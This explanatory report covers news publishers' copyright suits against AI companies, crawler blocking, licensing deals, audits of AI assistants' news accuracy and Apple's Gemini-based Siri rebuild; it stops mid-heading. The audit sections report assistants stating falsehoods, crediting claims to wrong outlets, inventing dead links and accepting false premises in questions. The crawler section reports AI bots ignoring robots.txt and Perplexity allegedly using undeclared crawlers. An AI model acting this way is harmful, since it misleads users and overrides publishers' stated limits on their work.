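The New York Times brought the most important news case, against OpenAI and Microsoft, in December 2023. Other publishers have since joined it, including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET. Together, the plaintiffs now assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI and Microsoft have asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, but he had not ruled by early November 2026.

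US law sets a standard minimum award of $750 per infringed work, which comes to $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. The publishers argue that every article counts as a separate work. If the court counted a whole newspaper edition as one work, the total would be far smaller.

OpenAI's supporters say that training copies articles to analyse them, and that nobody reads the copies. In September the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI, writing that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). The department also rejected the theory of market dilution, which holds that AI-generated text harms a market by flooding it, even if the text copies nothing. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the government calling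 this theory "deeply flawed". Microsoft also argued fair use that month, for both books and news, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

The publishers answered in a 76-page brief on 23 October. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their case. The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles, and did so for the same purpose the articles already served, bringing news to readers. They add that the companies' own experts admitted the models did not need news content to generalise. This point weakens the case that the copying was necessary, but it also suggests that an AI company could do without any one publisher's archive, which would lower the price of training rights.

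By then courts had also ruled on fair use in disputes over other kinds of work. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported that the first US appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled for the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. The start-up Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions as possible answers. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw research service.

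On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the ruling, arguing in particular that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are very few ways to express the idea.

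News publishers can use the point about competition, since a chatbot that answers news questions competes with news sites for readers. But Ross's system only returned passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain, and did not generate text. The ruling also doesn't bind Judge Stein, whose New York court is in a different circuit.

Earlier rulings concerned books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay authors €1.3bn to settle the claims over the pirated copies. Because the payment was for how Anthropic had obtained the books, it is a poor guide to what a publisher could win over articles on an open website. Also in June 2025, Judge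 Vince Chhabria ruled in Kadrey v. Meta that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but only on the record before him.

The first reported settlement in a news case came in May 2026, according to a tracker by Everything-PR, when the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo and OpenAI reached a deal that ended the newspaper's lawsuit. Folha had sued in August 2025.

### Why grounding is a different legal question

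With grounding, an AI company copies an article when someone asks a question, and its answer may give that person much of what they would have read the article for. This makes it harder to argue that the use is transformative and doesn't harm the market for the article. On 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief in the Times case supporting neither side. It agreed that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

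Most of the lawsuits over grounding are against Perplexity. The New York Times says Perplexity takes stories from behind the newspaper's paywall and delivers them to customers in real time. When lawyers for the Chicago Tribune's owner asked about the use of its work, Perplexity's lawyers replied that the company "does not train any models" with it. If that is true, a ruling that training is fair use would not help Perplexity in that case.

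In Japan, the newspaper company Yomiuri Shimbun accuses Perplexity of acquiring 119,467 of its articles in about five months of 2025 to produce answers. Yomiuri wants ¥16,500 (about £83) for each article, or about £9.9 million in total, plus compensation for lost advertising. Yomiuri chose the price per article itself, and no court has assessed it.

CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 after failing to agree on a licence. A Perplexity spokesperson replied, "You can't copyright facts." This is correct, and it is a serious obstacle for publishers, because an answer that reports a story's facts in new words may not infringe copyright. But it doesn't answer the whole claim, because the software may have copied the full article to write the answer, and some publishers' lawsuits allege that the answers repeat their wording. There are also trademark claims. The Chicago Tribune objects to Perplexity attributing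 invented content to the paper, much as the BBC objected to Apple's false alerts.

A group of publishers that includes The Guardian, The Atlantic and the Toronto Star has sued the Canadian AI company Cohere over training and grounding. They complain about "substitutional summaries" as well as word-for-word copying. An early ruling in their favor lets the claims go forward but doesn't settle whether such summaries are lawful.

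Even if OpenAI wins on training, therefore, AI companies might still need permission to use the day's news in their answers. Each new licence also helps the publishers a little in court, because a publisher can more easily show that unpaid use costs it money if companies routinely pay for that use.

### Blocking crawlers

Publishers can also make their work harder to take. In May 2026, Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes The Wall Street Journal, changed its policy to disallow all bots by default (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). Dow Jones lists the bots it allows, so it doesn't have to discover each new bot to keep it out. The list has more than 60 bots, including search engines' crawlers and three from OpenAI, which pays News Corp. Nolly Evans, Dow Jones's chief development officer, said everyone else "must negotiate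 and partner directly with us".

Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reported in June that Reuters and Time were using similar lists. The Atlantic allows only bots that belong to its licensing partners or send it significant traffic. But the practice is still rare. Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, found that about 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallowed all bots by default. Many of those sites belong to News Corp. Most publishers restrict only a fraction of the more than 2,000 AI-related bots that Known Agents has identified.

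Dow Jones gives its instructions to crawlers in robots.txt, the file that Apple's Applebot-Extended control also uses, but crawlers can ignore them. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes this happening at Bay City News, a local newsroom in California, which then found another way to block the bots. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such files. People Inc. blocks bots outright. When it began doing this by default at the start of 2026, the number of different bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

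Some publishers blocked Anthropic's crawlers to get the company to negotiate, and Claude struggled with questions about recent events without their latest stories. This may have contributed to the AP deal. But that deal covers only a feed of election results, and no one has reported a broader Anthropic licence for news articles.

Blocking gives publishers even less power over Google. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, alleged in a September 2025 lawsuit that it could not keep its stories out of Google's AI summaries and still appear normally in search results. A publisher that depends on Google for readers would lose many of them if it disappeared from search.

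Even so, blocking has some value in court, where the publishers in the Times case cite it as evidence that they never gave OpenAI an implied licence. But it also has drawbacks for everyone else. More than 340 local news sites in the US limit the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves web pages, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted by Techdirt. Major publishers that did the same earlier in the year feared that AI companies would take their stories from the archive's copies.

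### Who gets the money

Publishers present licences as ordinary payment for expensive work. CNN said in its dispute with Perplexity that reporting is often dangerous as well as costly, and that "there is no free option". Graham James, a Times spokesperson, argued that AI depends on this work to function and so has to help sustain it. Doug Leeds, co-founder of the licensing organisation Really Simple Licensing, made a similar argument to Adami about Napster, which let people share music files for free until lawsuits closed it. Listeners loved Napster, but Leeds argued that it would eventually have bankrupted the musicians and labels it depended on.

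Critics say a few large publishers collect most of the money. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told Adami that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more. In January 2025, publishers in India complained that OpenAI had partners in other countries but none in theirs. In its report on the Financial Times deal, CJR compared such agreements to Facebook's earlier offers to "the chosen few", publishers it invited to become paid launch partners for new products before it lost interest in news.

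The critics are right that few news organisations get paid. Everything-PR counts just over 40 publicly reported deals with publishers and platforms. Some cover many titles, but there are thousands of news organisations. Even among those with contracts, News Corp earns many times what OpenAI typically offered. AI companies pass over small sites partly because negotiating with one takes lawyers' time, as it does with a large site, but brings in far fewer stories. They can also often get the main facts of a local event from a news agency they already pay, unless the local site was the only one that sent a reporter.

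News Corp's journalism may well be worth the money, but a publisher's income from AI depends heavily on whether it can afford to sue, or has enough readers and titles for an AI company to miss it. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, told CNBC in November 2026 that his company tries to persuade AI companies to pay and sues them if they won't. Few local newspapers could make that threat. Several large publishers license their content to AI companies and sue at the same time. USA Today Co., for example, has licensed content to Microsoft and Perplexity and is suing OpenAI.

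In support of OpenAI, the Justice Department warned that a victory for The New York Times could put small publishers at a disadvantage, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times*. It also thought AI companies would suffer a competitive disadvantage if they had to pay for licences, as Albanese (2026) reported in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. It is hard to see how a loss for the Times would help small publishers get paid, since it would take away their main legal claim over training.

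### Collective licensing

If separate contracts are too much trouble for small publishers, many publishers could sell their work together. Musicians have long done this through collective management organisations, which negotiate for all their members, collect the royalties and divide them. An AI company would sign one contract instead of hundreds, and a site with three reporters would have the same contract as a national newspaper.

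IAC, then the parent company of Dotdash Meredith, made an early attempt to build a coalition of news publishers to bargain over AI licences. It collapsed because of "conflicting business incentives", according to an Axios report quoted by CJR. Dotdash Meredith later signed with OpenAI alone. A large publisher has a reason to leave such a group because it can probably get a better price for itself.

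Leeds's Really Simple Licensing has attracted more support since September 2025. Its file lets a website tell bots the terms on which they may use its content, instead of only telling them to stay out. A publisher can also join the RSL Collective, which plans to sell AI companies a blanket licence to all its members' content for a single price. Members could withdraw particular content or refuse a particular buyer. The collective had about 1,500 media members when Adami wrote, including The Guardian, the AP and Reddit. The members were still reviewing the licensing plan, which was not yet active and had produced no payments.

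In Britain, the BBC, the Financial Times and The Guardian helped found SPUR, which works on shared technical standards and a framework for licences. It does not negotiate for its members, who can make their own deals. The News/Media Alliance, a US trade group, has signed agreements with ProRata and the AI company Bria, but not with OpenAI, Google or Meta.

Danish publishers have gone furthest in negotiating collectively. Almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through DPCMO, an organisation publishers set up in 2021. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the short extracts in search results, though it still disagrees with Google about what its members' content is worth. ProRata has agreed to build a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed material.

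DPCMO has had no such success with the biggest AI developers. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google, which develops Gemini, did not dispute having trained on Danish content but would not pay for it. According to DPCMO, OpenAI also refused to join talks with a mediator appointed by the Danish government. Le Monde and Axel Springer, which negotiated for themselves, have had contracts with OpenAI for years, but no Danish publisher has one. In February 2026 DPCMO announced that it was taking OpenAI to court.

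## What tests of AI assistants found about news, 2025 and 2026

When Apple announced that its partnerships would make Siri AI more accurate, researchers had been testing other assistants on the news for almost two years. In the best-known tests of 2025, journalists found significant problems in about half the answers they checked. The best systems of 2026 answered most factual questions about the day's news correctly. They did much worse when a question contained a mistake, and they often failed to name the outlets whose reporting they used. It is still unclear whether paying a publisher improves the answers.

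### Three kinds of fault

An answer about the news can contain a false statement, credit a true statement to the wrong source, or include a link that is broken or does not support the text. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected examples of each problem for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

On 30 May 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot who the pope was. Copilot said it was Francis, and added that he had died on 21 April. Leo XIV had already succeeded him. Copilot gave the right date of death, so it evidently had up-to-date information, and the fault probably lay in how it wrote the answer.

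Copilot also cited "an analysis by ZDFheute", the news service of the German public broadcaster ZDF, for the claim that climate change had significantly increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. It was not false, but readers would have thought that ZDF had reached this conclusion itself, which matters because ZDF has to be impartial.

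ChatGPT made the same mistake about the pope when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked it. It added, correctly, that Francis was the first Jesuit pope and the first from Latin America, but linked to Wikipedia's article about Yle as the source. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also invented addresses that looked like real article pages but led nowhere, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed stories without explanation.

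The other faults are much harder for a user to catch than a dead link, which is obvious once clicked. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

### The tests of 2025

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024. *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) reported the results two months later. According to Nieman Lab, the BBC gave the assistants access to its website for the test and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects judged 362 answers and found significant issues in 51 percent. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reported that 19 percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced a factual error, and that 13 percent of the quotations from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

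The EBU and the BBC then repeated the test with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. They took 30 questions from people's actual searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and put them to the free versions of the same four assistants in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster.

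Testers found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. That figure covers more than factual errors, since an answer with correct facts but no links could also count. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31 percent of answers, compared with 20 percent for accuracy and 14 percent for missing context. The accuracy figure differed little between the assistants.

Results varied widely with the kind of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Apple's examples from June, such as the time of the next solar eclipse, are much more like the World Cup question.

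In the BBC's share of the answers, the proportion with significant issues fell from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second, even though the BBC switched from paid to free versions of several assistants. Its second sample was smaller, at 237 answers, and some of the questions were different.

The broadcasters' method had weaknesses. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add and which may have encouraged assistants to name a broadcaster whose work they had not used. The journalists were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, and the threshold for a "significant" issue left room for judgement. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another, though differences between languages could explain part of that. The broadcasters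 also had an interest in the result, since the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and the integrity of information.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the narrower question of whether AI search tools could find the source of a news story. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

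CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found that the AI search tools it tested answered more than 60 percent of queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 percent, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 answers. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had citations that led to error pages.

The Tow Center acknowledged that few people use a chatbot this way, and that it ran each query only once although answers vary between attempts. It asked all the companies for comment, but only OpenAI and Microsoft replied. Neither disputed the method or addressed the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy, and Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers.

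### Accuracy in 2026

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad test. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems. They gave 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four models with web search, using the versions available on 10 May 2026. Nearly half of the prompts came from real online discussions. Experts wrote others to expose weaknesses, and the rest were synthetic.

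Software divided each answer into separate factual claims, and an AI judge checked each one, searching the web when needed. An answer failed if any claim was false. The judges also scored the quality of the cited sources from 0 to 100, based on the type of source and whether a state controlled it.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Average share of false claims in an answer | Source-quality score |
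|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 8.9% | 0.85% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% | 73.7 |

The first two columns differ widely because each answer contains many claims. Gemini's answers averaged between 11 and 12 claims. Only about one claim in 33 was false, but roughly a quarter of the answers contained at least one false claim. Someone who asks Gemini for a single fact is therefore much less likely to get a false answer than the first column suggests.

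The real error rates may also be somewhat lower. When human experts checked the same claims, their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The AI judge tended to mark claims as false when the experts accepted them. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disputed claims and found that in 60 percent of them the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One answer, for instance, stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained, which is a less serious mistake than inventing an event.

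The judge ran on OpenAI's models and may have favoured answers from the OpenAI model, which ranked first by a wide margin. The ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that all four models made factual errors.

#### Questions about the same day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a test closer to what Apple promises with "real-time reporting". Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they generated questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages and gave them to six chatbots with web search. Each question asked for one detail, such as a figure or a place, and offered five possible answers. They collected 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

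Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent of questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 percent. GPT-5 scored 85.0 percent and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0 percent. On an earlier, somewhat different benchmark of current news questions, the best systems scored about 60 percent in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

Suzgun and colleagues removed the five answer options, which real users do not get, from one day's questions in April. Average accuracy fell from about 87 percent to between 70 and 71 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell the least, by about 11 points, though on a smaller set of questions.

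The researchers also used AI judges to classify the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 percent, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 33 percent, it had found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 percent, but models answered from English-language pages that put it at 10 to 12 percent. Only 3 percent of the errors came from misreading the right page, and less than 2 percent from dropping a qualifier such as "proposed".

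So the search step matters more than the writing step, at least for short factual questions. But a multiple-choice test gives a model few chances to drop a qualifier. That error could be much more common in longer answers, where a model might, for example, leave out that a strike settlement is tentative.

The models scored lowest in Hindi, at 79 percent, and between 89 and 91 percent in the other five languages tested. Siri AI does not offer Hindi. Of the six languages it does offer, the test covered only English and French, and the models did about equally well in both.

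#### When the question is wrong

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of a set of English questions. One question drew on a BBC report of the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53 percent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered version asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. A chatbot that answered "53 percent" credited the center's estimate to the wrong organisation.

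The four chatbots in this part of the test scored between 88 and 96 percent on the ordinary questions. On the altered questions, Grok 4's score fell to 70 percent and GPT-5's fell to 19 percent, which is close to what guessing would produce. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at noticing false premises but still accepted 20 percent of them. Each chatbot was given only 100 altered questions, which the researchers designed to mislead, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer.

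Chatbots did better against well-known falsehoods. In August 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published a test with 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the six chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than four search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reported that every chatbot caught the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. A prominent false story usually attracts reporting that contradicts it, which a chatbot can find, whereas nobody publishes a correction when one user misremembers a detail.

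#### Summarising an article that is already open

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit from July, tested how browsers with built-in AI summarised news articles they were given, without having to search for them. A language model compared every sentence of each summary with the original article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 15 percent or so contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

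The researchers concluded that AI summaries are more accurate than earlier manual audits had suggested. Their test was easier than answering a user's question, because the software already had the right article. Even so, 2.5 percent is one sentence in 40, and a publisher whose name is on the summary might still be concerned, as the BBC was about Apple's false alerts in 2024.

### Links without names

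Assistants had become better at providing links by 2026. In the February test by Suzgun and colleagues, the six chatbots gave at least one link in 85 to 98 percent of their answers when asked for sources, but those that cited more often were not reliably more accurate. Good sources were also poor evidence of accuracy. Wilde and colleagues found that Claude had the best sources of the four models but made false claims in 41 percent of its answers, while ChatGPT had weaker sources and far fewer errors.

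A link also does little for a publisher's reputation if the answer never mentions the publisher. Bridgman and Owen (2026) measured this at McGill University in *AI News Audit*. In late February 2026 they asked four of the cheaper models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, all with web search, about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. They varied the wording of each question. AI tools did much of the coding and analysis, and the two researchers reviewed the work.

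When the question named just the topic, 52 percent of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. Most answers covered at least some of what was distinctive in the original article, from 54 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 81 percent of Gemini's. Many readers would have had little reason to open the article.

The models could name their sources when prompted. When the question mentioned the outlet and asked for citations, Claude named the outlet in 97 percent of answers and Grok, the lowest, in 74 percent. Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving out the name is a design choice by the companies. This seems right, and it means Apple could decide how prominently Siri AI names its partner publishers. Apple has promised links but has not promised to name the publisher in the text. Naming the publisher would matter most when Siri AI reads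 an answer aloud.

### Whether a licence improves the answer

A licence could give an assistant articles it would otherwise not find. It could also come with a direct feed that identifies the publisher and correct address of each story, which should reduce broken links and links to copies on other sites.

Some of the 20 publishers in the Tow Center's test had contracts with the companies whose tools it tested. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately, though they sometimes got it wrong. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. The Texas Tribune was a Perplexity partner, but Perplexity's paid version linked to syndicated copies of three of the Tribune's ten stories. The EBU and BBC's guide for AI developers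 lists wrong attribution of syndicated stories as a separate type of error.

National Geographic had no agreement with Perplexity and blocked its crawlers. Perplexity's free version still identified all ten excerpts from the magazine's paywalled articles.

CJR concluded only that a licence did not guarantee accurate citation. The results support this well, but they don't show that licences have no effect, because the test used only ten excerpts per publisher and the publishers differed in many other ways, such as how widely other sites republish their stories. An earlier Tow Center study of ChatGPT, from November 2024, also included publishers with deals, publishers that were suing OpenAI and publishers with no connection to it. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said the AI companies intended to show partners' content accurately but had not committed to 100 percent accuracy.

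#### Which outlets get cited

Licences may influence whose work an assistant uses. In early 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, examined the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave to 100 invented queries about UK news. The Guardian, which has licensed its work to OpenAI, appeared in 58 percent of ChatGPT's answers, according to *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed*. The Telegraph appeared in only 4 percent. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that the BBC, the UK's most popular news outlet, did not appear in any answers from ChatGPT or Gemini.

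Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that, on average, a single news brand received 34 percent of each tool's citations to journalism. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen (2026) applied the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to IPPR's data. The index sums the squares of all the outlets' shares, so a few dominant outlets raise it sharply. He found AI answers much more concentrated than other ways of reaching news.

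OpenAI disputed the impression that its sources were narrow. It told City AM that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources", and that the BBC was missing because OpenAI respects its choice to keep its content out (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Blocking could therefore explain the BBC's absence, so the absence isn't clear evidence of an effect of licensing. The Guardian's high share could also have other explanations, since its website is free to read and many other sites link to it. Perplexity, however, cited the BBC widely even though the BBC blocks its crawlers.

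#### Access without a licence

Assistants can often answer correctly without the original article. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude never cited the BBC but correctly answered 90 percent of the questions taken from BBC stories, because the facts were available elsewhere. When Bridgman and Owen published their audit in Canada, no news organisation there had an AI licence comparable to those in the US and Britain. The models covered distinctive reporting from paywalled Canadian outlets 64 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for free ones. They mostly found the same news on free sites, though some cited paywalled pages directly.

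Many outlets cover major events, so a licence should add least to answers about them and most to answers about events that only one newsroom reported. Suzgun and colleagues found that failed searches were most common for very local details and for specific people and organisations. A licence could fix those failures only where the assistant had not been allowed to use the article, not where the search system ranked it too low.

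Access did not prevent errors in the EBU study either. Participating broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers removed the blocks while collecting the answers, so the assistants could reach their articles much as if they had permission. The journalists still found significant issues in 45 percent of the answers. But the broadcasters did not ask the same questions with the blocks in place, so the study can't show how much worse the answers would have been without access.

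None of these tests isolates the effect of a licence. A researcher could do that by putting the same questions to the same assistant with and without the licensed articles. An AI company could do this easily by switching off the licensed material for a random share of questions. A researcher could also compare answers from before and after a contract took effect, but would need to include similar publishers whose status had not changed, because companies update their assistants all the time. Apple has not published any test of either kind for Siri AI.

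### Gemini's results

Gemini's results are the most tempting ones to apply to Siri AI, because Apple based Siri AI's models on Gemini. They also vary enormously:

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, December 2024 | Standard | Significant accuracy issues in 46% of answers |
| Tow Center, February 2025 | Not specified | One completely correct answer in 200; more than half had invented or broken links |
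| EBU and BBC, May and June 2025 | Free version (2.5 Flash in the BBC's tests) | Significant sourcing issues in 72% of answers, against 24% or less for the others |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 3 Flash and 3 Pro | 95.6% and 93.7% correct on multiple-choice questions |
| Bridgman and Owen, February 2026 | 3 Flash | Linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of answers; named a Canadian source in 2% |
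| Wilde and colleagues, May 2026 | 3.1 Pro | At least one false claim in 24.6% of answers |

In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini was about as accurate as its competitors but did poorly overall because of its sourcing. It gave no direct link in 42 percent of its answers, and in 54 percent it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check. When asked about the Los Angeles fires, for example, it attributed a list of causes to CBC News, but none of its five links went to CBC. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash included links in 98 percent of its answers. The two tests used different questions and instructions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Google had improved Gemini's linking.

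These figures do not show how well Siri AI would perform. The researchers tested Gemini together with Google's search, and search strongly affected the results. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70 percent of all errors to finding the wrong material or none, and when they switched off web search for the English questions, the chatbots' scores fell by between 31 and 46 percentage points. Siri AI draws on pages that Apple's own system crawls and ranks, and now on the partner publishers' reporting. Even with a good model, it would do worse than Gemini if its search were weaker, and it could do better if it had better access to news.

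Apple's instructions to the model matter too. In the Canadian audit, Gemini almost never named a Canadian source when asked a plain question about a topic, but it named the outlet in 95 percent of answers when the question mentioned the outlet and asked for citations. Apple can write similar instructions into Siri AI without changing the model. Speed may also matter. Wilde and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at a high reasoning setting and allowed up to 15 minutes for each request, far longer than anyone would wait for a voice assistant.

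## How Siri was rebuilt, 2024 to October 2026

Apple first previewed the new Siri in June 2024 as an assistant that would take account of a user's situation and carry out tasks inside apps, according to AppleInsider. These features depended far more on the user's own messages, emails and calendar than on news. Siri could also pass certain questions to ChatGPT, in which case OpenAI supplied the answer.

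### The delay and the lawsuit

Apple promoted these features heavily when it launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024. In March 2025 it postponed them and withdrew the advertisements after several months, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Apple-Siri-Settlement-May-2026* (2026). The Keyword reported that a team under Apple executive Mike Rockwell then rebuilt Siri around a large language model.

Customers brought a class action in federal court in California. They alleged that Apple had misled them into buying phones by marketing AI features that did not yet exist, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The two sides settled in December 2025, and the terms became public on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026). Eligible US buyers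 would get $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claimed. At $25 each, the settlement would cover 10 million devices before deducting lawyers' fees.

### Plans for an answer engine

Apple's need for news came from a second project, an "answer engine" for searching the web. Bloomberg's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025) reported that Apple called it World Knowledge Answers internally and hoped to release it in spring 2026. According to MacRumors, Apple had also considered a separate search app that would work like a chatbot.

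An assistant can look up a hotel booking with only access to the user's email, but to answer questions on "virtually any topic", as Apple later said Siri AI could, it needs a constant supply of new reporting, which Apple does not produce.

### The agreement with Google

Apple also needed a better language model, and it considered several suppliers. Bloomberg reported talks with Google as early as March 2024, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. In June 2025, reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as possible partners, according to Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026).

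Apple chose Google as its partner, and the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026). The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple's AI features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June Apple described the finished models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

"Based on" could mean that Apple started with Gemini's own parameters and trained them further, or that it trained a smaller model to imitate Gemini's output, a technique called distillation. The companies have not said which method they used, or whether they used both. A phone is certainly not running the largest model. Bloomberg put the custom Gemini model at about 1.2 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as Apple's smallest current model.

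Apple has also not explained how closely Siri AI's answers will match those of Google's own Gemini app.

#### On the device and on servers

Apple's models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for AI requests. Apple says that these servers do not store users' personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. If so, Google should not be able to see the data. But the January reference to Google's "cloud technology" leaves it unclear what part Google's own infrastructure plays.

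A component called the system orchestrator connects the models to other software, including the Spotlight index, which helps find a user's own content, and the App Toolbox, a set of app actions. Both work entirely on the device. News articles are not stored there, so the device has to contact a search service to answer a news question, even if a model on the phone could write the answer.

Apple's most powerful on-device model runs only on newer hardware with enough memory, such as the iPhone 17 Pro. Apple says it makes voices more expressive and dictation more accurate, but does not claim that it answers questions about the world better, so an iPhone 16 owner may get equally good news answers.

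#### What the companies did not disclose

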